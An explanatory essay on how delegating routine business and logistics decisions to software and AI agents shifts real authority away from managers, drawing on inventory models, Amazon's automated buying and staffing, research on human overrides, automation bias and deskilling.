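# What happens to human control when AI makes operational decisions in business and logistics

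## Operational decisions and what it means to delegate them

An operational decision is a frequent, routine choice that keeps a business running, such as an order quantity, a delivery route, a price or a shift. Management theory places these choices below strategic and tactical ones. A supermarket chain might make a strategic decision to enter a new country, a tactical decision about which suppliers to use there, and operational decisions about restocking the shelves each night. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the operational level as the most procedural of the three and usually the easiest to check against results. Both properties make operational decisions the natural ones to delegate to software.

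Delegation means letting a system make a decision that a person used to make, whether or not anyone can still overrule it. Businesses have delegated some operational decisions to software for decades. Retailers such as Amazon have handed over much of their buying, and since 2025 a few companies have let AI agents run entire small shops. These agents are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as email or payment software.

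Each of these decisions matters very little, but a chain with 400 shops and 10,000 products faces four million stock decisions a day. Together they determine what people can buy, how much food is wasted and when thousands of employees work. No staff could check every one, so whether people still control the business depends on what they can see and change without checking decisions individually.

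### One product through the loop

Suppose a supermarket chain sells a chilled lasagne fresh each day. Forecasting software uses past sales at each shop, the day of the week, the weather, holidays and planned promotions to estimate a range of likely demand. For one shop tomorrow, it might predict an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The forecast doesn't move any goods by itself. Ordering software combines it with the stock on the shelf, the stock already on its way, the lead time (the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods) and the costs of having too few or too many. A purchase order then goes to the factory.

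Suppose the factory can make only 38,000 lasagnes when the shops have asked for 43,600. Allocation software compares the shops' forecasts and stocks, decides which shops will get less than they asked for, and sends the warehouse a picking list. Routing software uses addresses, delivery windows, vehicle capacity, traffic and legal limits on driving hours to give each driver a sequence of stops. In the late afternoon, pricing software uses the remaining stock, the hours until the use-by date and earlier markdowns to set a new price on the electronic shelf label. Staffing software uses expected deliveries and customers, contracts and availability to draw up a rota that includes someone to work at the loading door at six in the morning.

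Tomorrow's forecast then uses today's sales, which all of these actions helped shape. If the shop ran out at noon, the till recorded 70 sales on a day when 110 people wanted a lasagne. An employee at the chiller would have noticed the shortage at once, but unless the software corrects for the empty shelf, it forecasts lower demand and orders less, and the shop runs out even earlier.

Chin and colleagues describe this structure in general terms taken from cybernetics, the study of regulation by feedback. A control loop continually repeats three steps: sensing, decision-making and intervention. The sensing has to include the effects of the last intervention. They compare a loop that omits its own effects to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies the last. The lasagne forecast goes wrong in a similar way, except that the signal shrinks.

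### Degrees of delegation

A firm can hand over any of these steps by degrees. The table follows a single order for 109 lasagnes.

| Degree | What happens to the order | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | A screen shows 109 and the manager enters an order | No order goes out |
| It acts after approval | The system drafts the order and waits for the manager to confirm | No order goes out |
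| It acts unless vetoed | The system announces the order and sends it at a set hour | 109 arrive |
| It acts and reports | The system sends the order and lists it in a morning summary | 109 arrive |
| It acts alone | The system sends the order and notifies nobody | 109 arrive |

The largest change comes between approval and veto, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If orders need approval, a busy or absent manager blocks them all, whereas under a veto they all go through. A ten-minute veto window at three in the morning amounts to letting the system act alone. A firm will usually mix the degrees of delegation, with routes that bind drivers immediately, rotas that wait for a supervisor, and orders that need a signature only above a certain size.

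### Steering a system that chooses every order

Operations researchers' standard model of the ordering step is the newsvendor model, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose the lasagne sells for 10, costs the shop 4, and fetches 1 if left at closing time. Ordering one unit too few costs the shop 6 in lost margin (Cu, the underage cost), and ordering one too many costs it 3 (Co, the overage cost).

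Adding one more lasagne to an order of size Q earns 6 if demand exceeds Q and loses 3 otherwise. It pays as long as 6 times the chance of selling the extra one exceeds 3 times the chance of being stuck with it. The two are equal when the probability that stock covers demand is Cu/(Cu + Co), here 6/9, or two in three. The teaching notes *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* derive the same condition by setting the slope of the expected-cost curve to zero. For normally distributed demand, the two-in-three point is 0.43 standard deviations above the average, so the best order is 100 + 0.43 × 20, or about 109.

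Suppose the owner worries that a customer who finds the chiller empty will shop elsewhere next week, and puts the cost of that at 3. The teaching notes *Shortage Penalty* add such a penalty to the underage cost, so Cu becomes 9, the ratio rises to 9/12, and the order rises to about 113. An owner who minds waste more than empty shelves could instead add 3 to the cost of each leftover, which brings the ratio to one half and the order to 100. The system chooses every quantity, but whoever sets the costs still steers it without changing any order directly.

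The owner controls only one of several inputs that determine the order, and some of the others can change without the owner's decision. Accounting for the disappointed customer moved the order by fewer than five units, and a forecast that runs five units low would cancel that change without anybody having decided to cancel it. If the pricing system finds a way to sell leftovers at 3 instead of 1, a surplus lasagne costs the shop only 1, and the best order rises to about 121.

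There is still a good case for delegating this step. In laboratory experiments, people who face the newsvendor problem tend to order too close to average demand and to adjust their orders toward the previous period's sales. Software that applies the formula avoids both habits and can calculate orders for every product in every shop before the evening deadline.

### Formal and real authority

The degrees in the table describe who has the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call this right "formal authority." They distinguish it from "real authority," which is effective control over the decision, and show why different parties can hold the two. In their example, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

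Their model has a boss and a subordinate choosing among projects. With probability E the boss learns what each project would pay and picks her favourite, worth B to her. With probability e the subordinate learns it. When only he is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests coincide. She accepts because choosing without information could turn out worse. Her expected return is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of informing herself. She can overrule him at any time, but she has no reason to when she lacks the information.

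In the model, being informed through checking is worth (1 − αe)B to the boss. That is 0.7B with a mediocre subordinate, say α = 0.5 and e = 0.6, and about 0.07B with an excellent one, say α = 0.95 and e = 0.98. So the better the subordinate, the less the boss gains from checking his work, and the more real authority passes to him. This happens without anyone making a mistake, and the boss may well be better off. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency have a similar effect, because a boss with more subordinates learns less about each, and a short deadline leaves time only for a cursory look. A stock manager with several thousand order lines and a six o'clock cut-off has both problems.

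They also describe contingent delegation, which is close to "acts and reports" in the table. The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the boss can stop him afterwards at a cost, so she does so only when the stakes exceed that cost. In operational decisions, errors too small to be worth stopping individually can add up to a large loss. An order five lasagnes too large loses the shop at most 15, which is less than it would cost to turn a lorry round, but the same error in all 400 shops loses up to 6,000 a night.

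Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, and only part of their argument applies to software. In their model, the main benefit of granting freedom is initiative, because people search harder for good projects when they expect the boss to leave them alone. Ordering software computes the same number whether or not anyone overrules it. It also has no career interests, so any gap between its choices and the owner's interests must have another cause, such as a wrong cost or an outdated forecast. The argument about information does apply, since people who don't know enough to pick a better number will accept the one on the screen, even if they have the right to refuse it.

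### Three ways to lose control

Delegating these decisions does not in itself mean losing control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a delivery company that sets routes, schedules and bonuses controls its deliveries if the parcels reliably arrive on time, even though it doesn't steer the trucks itself. They add that a control loop can act on a subsystem as well as on the outside world. In the supermarket example, the manager who used to watch the chiller now watches the ordering software. She reads figures for waste and empty shelves, decides whether something is wrong, and adjusts the costs or the limits. People have moved from an inner loop to an outer one, and whether they remain in control depends on whether the outer loop works. It can fail in three quite different ways.

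People may be unable to overrule the system. An order may have reached the factory at two in the morning, the software may offer no way to cancel it, or the only employee with the right permissions may have left. Staff may then receive a delivery they already knew was a mistake.

Managers may also be able to overrule the system but unable to judge when they should. The newsvendor model shows how hard this judgement is. With the original costs, the best policy leaves the shop short on one day in three, so an empty chiller or a full bin at closing time is poor evidence of a bad order. To tell a faulty system from bad luck, a manager needs a long run of days or an independent forecast. Without either, she will interfere at random or stop interfering, and her authority over the orders will be only formal.

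In the remaining case, people no longer set the goal. The cancel button works and the staff understand the figures, but the costs used to decide what counts as a good order came from a supplier's default settings or from somebody who typed them in years ago. Suppose the leftover value of 1 dates from when a local farm bought the unsold lasagnes. The farm has since closed, and disposal costs 2 per unit. The right order is now 100, but the system will keep ordering 109, which was right for the old value, until someone remembers the setting and updates it. Chin and colleagues treat the power to *re-set* goals as part of being in control for a similar reason, since a target that once served the business can later harm it.

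Managers can lose control in different ways, which need different remedies. A stop button doesn't help a manager who cannot tell when to press it, and good training doesn't restore control over a system whose target was chosen by another company.

Chin and colleagues instead list four requirements for control: setting goals, a working loop, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and alignment between the goals of the parts and the whole. Capacity matters here because a person who can examine fifty orders a day cannot supervise ten thousand, however good her judgement is. Their definition includes the word "reliably" but leaves its meaning to context, which makes the definition hard to apply in borderline cases. They usefully insist that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. When a chain centralises its ordering software, a shop manager who once chose her own stock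 loses control of it, while head office, which now sets the costs for 400 shops, may have more control than before.

### How far delegation has gone

The best recent figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. McKinsey, the consulting firm that ran the survey, sells advice on adopting AI. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

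Financial results have not kept pace. Only 37 per cent of respondents said AI of any kind had raised their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the 39 per cent in McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025).

Most of the scaling is also happening outside supply chain work. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the same survey, 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, against 5 per cent in supply chain or inventory management and 3 per cent in manufacturing. The industry samples are small, with 61 respondents in travel and logistics.

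These numbers measure delegation only loosely. An agent that drafts purchase orders for a manager to approve can count as scaled, just like one that sends them. The count also excludes conventional forecasting and reordering software, because the survey defines agents as systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that respondents most often reported cost savings from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Because so few organisations are scaling agents in supply chains, older and less conspicuous software may well account for much of the saving there, and for much of the delegation.

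## How decision authority moves from managers to software

Amazon's retail buying shows how older software took over decisions from well-paid people. For years the company's "vendor managers" chose what to stock. The manager responsible for Tide, for example, worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed and when, agreed a price with the manufacturer and placed the orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, follows the job from 2012, when Amazon set out to automate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a Bloomberg report from June 2018, covers much of the same period. Both rely on the memories of former employees, including two of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts.

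### Hands off the Wheel

In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to decide which products each warehouse should stock, when, in what quantity and at what price. If shoppers were predictable, algorithms might be able to make those decisions. Staff called the effort Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, found people still doing much of the forecasting by hand. His team first tried textbook methods, which worked for 100 or perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large volumes, but Amazon had 20 million products, and the methods failed on those that sold only occasionally. The team spent several years on alternatives, running each new formula on the previous year's orders and comparing the result with Amazon's actual numbers under human buyers.

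Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them to vendor managers as advice. Managers could see how many units the software predicted each region would need, but they still decided what to order.

In 2015 Amazon renamed the project Hands off the Wheel and began expecting vendor managers to let the system act by default. Senior management soon set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that were to happen without human intervention.

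Managers could still override the system, but Amazon made this steadily harder. At first, according to the Los Angeles Times, a manager could easily raise an order if a brand told Amazon about a coming marketing campaign and the algorithm hadn't predicted the extra demand. Later she had to justify the change. In some cases, Kantrowitz found, she also needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive who ran a whole product category almost like a separate company. Each override also worsened a figure that the leadership was watching, while letting the order stand took no effort, so managers became reluctant to intervene. Amazon had moved most of the real authority over orders to the software, even though managers kept the right to override it.

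Negotiation moved to software in about 2016, beginning with "lightning deals," the short promotions that Amazon runs around holidays. Makers of handbags or phone accessories had previously called their vendor manager to arrange one. Now they logged into a portal, where software determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy. This saved thousands of hours, but it probably also removed one way for managers to hear about coming campaigns, the kind of news that had justified an override.

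The staff could see that the program threatened their jobs. At a meeting about the targets, one former employee, whom Kantrowitz calls Tim, asked whether he and his colleagues should look for different jobs, since their work was eliminating their current ones. People laughed, and the presenter eventually conceded that the program would reduce human involvement. Tim later described product categories where staffing had fallen from 12 people to three in two years.

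The managers who remained spent more of their time auditing the system. In another extract from the book, published in TheWrap, Herbrich says their work shifted from choosing quantities to finding out which of the algorithm's inputs were wrong. For example, the system was failing to produce forecasts for some basic fashion products, including white socks. Herbrich couldn't believe that socks were hard to forecast, so he ordered a review of the data. It found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them created by misspellings and non-standard names. The forecasts recovered once his team standardised the colours.

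A vendor manager could have corrected the sock order by hand, but that would have fixed only one product, and only until the next order. Cleaning up the labels fixed every product with the same fault. This is an advantage of the new arrangement, but it shifts the power to correct mistakes to someone who understands the data and has permission to change it. Authority at Amazon therefore went partly to software, partly to the people who maintained its inputs, and partly upwards, to the category managers who approved exceptions and the executives who set the targets. Someone also had to notice the fault, which was easy with socks because people know that they sell steadily. A bad forecast for an obscure car part would have been harder to spot.

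### The case for the transfer

The argument from scale is hard to rebut. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a vendor manager could handle a few hundred products twenty years earlier and between 10,000 and 100,000 by the time they spoke. An Amazon spokesperson said he meant these numbers only as an illustration, but they still show the problem. A catalog of 20 million products would need 40,000 vendor managers if each handled 500 products, but only 2,000 if each handled 10,000. To keep people in charge of every order, Amazon would have had to sell far fewer products or charge more for them.

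Amazon's retail team also faced an awkward comparison with the company's marketplace, where outside merchants listed and priced their own goods with hardly any help from Amazon's staff. People familiar with the business told Bloomberg that one person on the marketplace side might deliver more growth than a retail team of 15. One of them put the marketplace's operating margin at 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for retail.

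The software also seems to have made better decisions. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, complained to Kantrowitz about losing the freedom to order, but she told Bloomberg, "It's a better model." Her opinion carries some weight because the change reduced her own authority. However, neither account gives error rates from before and after the change, and most of the other praise comes from people who built the systems or managed the business. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, credits the present supply-chain systems with saving hundreds of millions of dollars a year, on an undated page.

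Automation also relieved workers of tedious inventory spreadsheets, which they were glad to give up. Many vendor managers became product or program managers, who develop new products and services for Amazon. Jeff Wilke, who ran the consumer business, called this freeing people for invention. Amazon similarly says it used Hands off the Wheel to automate tasks so that it could reassign people and do more with its existing staff.

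That seems a fair description of what happened to many of the vendor managers, but it was never guaranteed. Quartz reported that some Amazon staff took a June 2025 memo about generative AI from the chief executive, Andy Jassy, as notice that AI would replace them. Amazon then laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January, according to Fortune (2026). Cuts on that scale have many causes, and automated buying can explain only a small part of them. But reassignment works only while a firm has other jobs it wants people to do, and those jobs can run out long after the decisions have moved to software.

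### From advice to enforcement in the warehouses

In June 2025, Amazon announced a new model that predicts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. Earlier systems relied on sales history, and the new one also uses information such as weather patterns and holiday schedules. The model therefore includes some of what vendor managers once contributed, such as knowing that a holiday was coming.

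In April 2026 Abhishek Gupta, Amazon's director of forecasting, told Supply Chain Dive that the company's Supply Chain Optimization Technology "is deciding what items to buy" and where to place them. The same month, Amazon offered other companies a product built partly on that technology, with the promise that "humans stay in control." The two statements are compatible, since customers can delegate less to the software than Amazon does. The product's AI agents set up and update the forecasts. They also ask planners about things like upcoming promotions, so planners who once changed orders themselves now supply information that the system may use to change them.

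Amazon has built human overrides into its staffing software. In a post for AWS, two Amazon employees describe a platform that prepares the assumptions for labour plans at more than 100 North American sorting centres. It calculates 31 measures, such as attendance and packages handled per hour, for the next 13 weeks. On Tuesdays the people who run each site can override the numbers. The platform approves small changes automatically and sends large ones to a regional manager, who decides on Wednesday. If the manager refuses a change, the original number stands.

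Planners used to argue over these numbers on video calls and kept no systematic record. The platform now logs the old value, the new value, the person responsible and the reason. It has also cut the time each planner spends on assumptions from more than ten hours a week to three or four. Delegating this way arguably gives management more control than before, because someone can check later which overrides were right. Amazon's stated goal in the post is still full automation with "minimal manual intervention," and the old phrase "hands-off-the-wheel" appears in both employees' biographies.

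In July 2026 Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and messages, that managers in some Amazon warehouses had ignored or worked around software that moves workers between areas as package volumes change. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) says that the software rechecks staffing every few minutes, and that Amazon projected it could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Managers complained that it recommended staff cuts in response to brief lulls and took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it accounted for the fact that a tall, heavy man was better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman under five feet.

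Another manager asked the engineers to switch the system off immediately and let him explain later. Minutes later, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement, according to Newmoney's *Amazon*. People could still override the system at that site on that day.

The managers' motives were mixed. iFeng's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), which reproduces more of the documents, reports that some managers wanted to keep extra workers to protect output in their own area, and that Amazon had found overstaffed sites and time records that had been edited to hide hours. Amazon concluded that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. One planning document contained the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

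Amazon rejected the story's premise. It said that it was testing the tools at a few American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. The reporting establishes that Amazon ran a pilot, met some determined resistance and had a plan to overcome it, but not that it has imposed the software across its warehouses.

Amazon has also tightened control over its use of AI when mistakes were serious enough. Fortune reported in March 2026 that, after outages on its shopping site, the company introduced "controlled friction," its term for extra scrutiny of AI-assisted changes to the most important parts of the site.

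### When overrides help and when they hurt

Whether Amazon's warehouse managers deserved to win their argument depends on how good their overrides were. Researchers have studied the quality of overrides at several other firms. At most of these firms, software proposed or made the decision and people could change it. The online fashion retailer Zalando is typical. Algorithms price the vast majority of its products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

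In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) gave merchants at a car parts retailer the power to override a data-driven tool and measured the effect on profit. Overall, the overrides reduced profit. They helped with products whose sales were still growing, where past sales were a poor guide and a merchant might well have information that the tool lacked, but they reduced profit on mature and declining products.

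In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes and colleagues studied supply-chain forecasts at four companies. Planners tended to improve the software's forecast when they made large changes, but their small changes often made it worse. Planners usually need a definite reason to make a large change, such as a lost customer or a new promotion, but they can make small ones with little reason. Upward changes also did worse than downward ones, which suggests that planners were optimistic about sales.

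Given those results, the approval rule for Amazon's staffing plans seems a little odd. Its size threshold lets through the small changes that Fildes and colleagues would distrust and makes large ones harder to make. The rule is defensible, since a large mistake does more damage than a small one, and findings about sales forecasts may not apply to staffing assumptions. But a firm that measures only the delay, and never checks which changes were right, could discourage its most useful overrides.

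People sometimes override a system because its goal is incomplete. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues studied supermarket managers who kept moving the software's orders from busy days to quiet ones. The managers were spreading out the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves. The software ignored the cost of that work, so their changes looked like interference when judged by stock alone. Including the cost in the calculation left the managers with less to correct.

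Sun and colleagues applied the same idea in warehouses run by the Chinese retailer Alibaba, in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022). An algorithm told packers which box to use and how to arrange the items, but packers sometimes switched to a larger box because they could see that the algorithm's solution wouldn't work or because it was too fiddly to carry out. Switching took time, so the researchers trained a model to predict when packers would do it and gave them a larger box from the start in those cases. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm, and the new one led to fewer switches and faster packing. This improvement would not have been possible if the warehouses had forced packers to follow the algorithm, because the researchers needed data on when packers switched to train the model.

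Overrides in these studies helped when people had information that the software lacked, and did harm when people adjusted decisions that it already handled well. A firm that wants to keep the useful overrides has to tell these two situations apart, which it can't do from the average effect of all overrides.

Suppose a company places 1,000 orders, 950 of them ordinary and 50 unusual because of, say, a promotion or a closed road. The system's orders are off by 10 per cent on the ordinary ones and 40 per cent on the unusual ones. The manager's are off by 12 and 10 per cent respectively.

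| Who decides | 950 ordinary orders | 50 unusual orders | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides everything | 10% | 40% | 11.5% |
| The manager decides everything | 12% | 10% | 11.9% |
| The manager decides only the unusual orders | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The system's average error is lower than the manager's. A firm that compares only those two averages will remove her overrides, including the 50 most valuable ones, and will have an error of 11.5 per cent when it could have had 10 per cent.

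She can improve on the system without being very good at spotting the unusual orders. Taking over an unusual order reduces its error by 30 percentage points, while needlessly changing an ordinary one adds 2. If she catches all 50 unusual orders, she can also change 750 ordinary ones before the gain disappears. Suppose she overrides 400 orders, 50 unusual and 350 ordinary. An auditor could correctly report that seven in eight of her overrides were on orders where she does worse than the system, yet the average error would have fallen to 10.7 per cent. If she picked orders at random, she would do slightly worse than the system however many she changed, so her value depends entirely on knowing when to step in.

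The pattern in the example is invented, but Herbrich's team found something like it when their early methods worked on popular products and failed on those that sold sporadically. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

Amazon's planners argued in one document that nobody can measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. For staffing, this is partly right. If a manager refuses to move five workers, nobody finds out what the move would have achieved. But if the company enforces every decision, it can't learn how well the manager's own plan would have worked. To compare the two, it could enforce the system's decisions on a random sample of shifts, honour managers' overrides on the rest, and compare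 unusual shifts separately.

### How a better system can leave people less informed

The manager in the example always knows what to do with an unusual order. Getting that knowledge takes effort, such as calling suppliers, reading the trade press or walking round the warehouse. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask what happens to that effort when a firm installs a good AI system. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority by giving the boss an AI system that looks for the best project on her behalf.

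E is now the chance that the system finds the firm's favourite project, at no extra cost, and e is the chance that a human employee learns what the projects are worth, at a personal cost that rises with e. As before, the firm's favourite is worth B to it and the employee's is worth αB. If the system has the final say, the firm's expected return has the same form as the boss's in the original model:

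EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The employee's effort e now matters only in the fraction 1 − E of cases where the system finds nothing. If her favourite project is worth b to her, a small increase in e is worth (1 − E)b, so she gains less from staying informed as the system improves.

Giving the employee the final say helps a little, because she can then use her knowledge even when the system has a recommendation. Extra effort is then worth (1 − βE)b, where β is the share of her own benefit that she would get from the firm's preferred project. But her effort still falls as E rises, because she can accept the system's suggestion instead of finding out for herself. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as falling "asleep at the wheel." In this model, the employee makes less effort because she has correctly worked out that learning about the projects is no longer worth as much trouble, not because she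 has lost skill or become distracted.

Athey and colleagues use a simple case in which b is 1 and the cost of effort is e²/2, so the employee chooses e = 1 − E when the system decides. Let α and β both be 0.9, which means that she and the firm want nearly the same things. Without a system, she learns everything and the firm gets 0.9B. Suppose the firm then installs a free system that finds the correct answer half the time, and lets it decide. Her chance of being informed drops to one half, and the firm's return falls to 0.725B. If she keeps the final decision instead, the firm gets 0.72B, so the system leaves the firm worse off either way.

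A much better system reverses that loss: in this example the firm gains once E passes about 0.89, and at E = 0.95 it gets 0.952B. The firm is then right to install the system, but the employee is informed only 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, the system handles 950, and she knows what to do in two or three of the remaining 50, so the firm has lost nearly all of its backup.

The simple cost function exaggerates this, since no real employee learns everything when she works alone. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that the system either finds the right project or reports nothing, so everyone knows when the employee's knowledge matters. The ordering system in the earlier example was wrong by 40 per cent on unusual orders and gave no sign of it.

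Athey and colleagues advise a firm to let the system decide, and to keep improving it, if it is good enough. They call this replacement AI. If the system is weak, and the employee shares the firm's goals and works about as hard whatever the system's quality, she should decide with its help, which they call augmentation AI. If her effort depends strongly on the system's quality, the firm may do best to deliberately limit the system. It can let an "unreliable" AI decide but keep it less accurate than it could be, so that she has a reason to stay informed. Or it can let her decide and give her an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices she dislikes so much that she works to find better ones.

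A retailer seems unlikely to make its own forecasts worse on purpose, and the paper offers no data on whether any firm has. It also considers only who decides, not pay or job design. A firm could instead reward its managers for finding out about the promotion or the closed road. Amazon's targets for hands-off decisions gave vendor managers the opposite incentive, because managers who found a reason to change an order risked missing the target if they changed it.

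## Why human supervision weakens after the handover

A firm could pay its managers to stay informed and still end up with poor supervision. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also watch the system and take over when it fails, and both jobs become harder as the system improves.

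An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Manual skills fade without use, and an experienced operator may lose hers after years of monitoring. Her knowledge of the process fades too, because people best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noticed that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

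After the handover, the operator has to judge the decisions of a system that the firm installed because it decides better than she does. She can't repeat its calculations at its speed, so she can only check whether the results look acceptable. Errors are also few and hard to detect, because organisations use AI only where it performs very well, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025).

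### What it takes to check every order

Suppose a distributor's software places 2,000 orders a day, and a person needs three minutes to check an order against stock, recent sales and the supplier's terms. Checking them all takes 100 hours, or 12.5 people working eight hours each. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, there are two errors a day among them. Each person checks 160 orders a day and comes across an error about once every six working days.

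Most of their objections will also be mistaken. Suppose the team catches both errors but objects to 1 per cent of the good orders as well, perhaps because nobody told them about a promotion. They then raise 20 mistaken objections and two correct ones, so only one objection in 11 is right. A reviewer who has learned this has good reason to doubt herself when she disagrees with the software. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2*, a legal commentary, similarly observes that when a system is right 99.7 per cent of the time, scepticism about any one output can feel irrational.

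Attention is a separate problem. Citing Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance (staying alert for rare signals), Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This limit may not apply exactly to order checking, which gives people something to do every three minutes, but having something to do doesn't ensure that they pay attention. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, yet Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can presumably also click "approve" without noticing what is in the order.

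*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents produce work faster than people can review it. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious error gets through.

### Accepting work that looks right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and so accept its wrong recommendations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise an AI agent that usually appears to have succeeded. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent error, which the checks missed. The researchers had warned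 everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the study had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had nearly always done some checking, but much of it could not have exposed the error. In one task, for example, the code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A stock manager who checks only that today's order resembles last week's is making the same mistake as the people who reran the example.

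In 35 cases, participants produced a result that could have revealed the error, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

People may also relax quickly after seeing a failure. In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the comparison as suggestive.

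It's hard to say how much of this was automation bias, because no group reviewed the same code believing that a person had written it. Some of the failures may reflect the difficulty of finding bugs. Success also varied from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks, and this experiment used such tasks. In one respect, though, its reviewers had an easier job than those in an ordering office, because four of every six tasks contained an error, whereas the distributor's reviewers go six days between errors.

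### Whether skills fade

The most-discussed evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

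This was an observational study, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to the Science Media Centre UK that the extra workload might explain the result (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The study's results with AI support his caution, because doctors using it still found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Lost skill could explain that drop only if it outweighed the AI's help, whereas busier clinics or different patients could lower detection rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy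 hardly changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

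| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. A moderate loss is still possible, since the trial's margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

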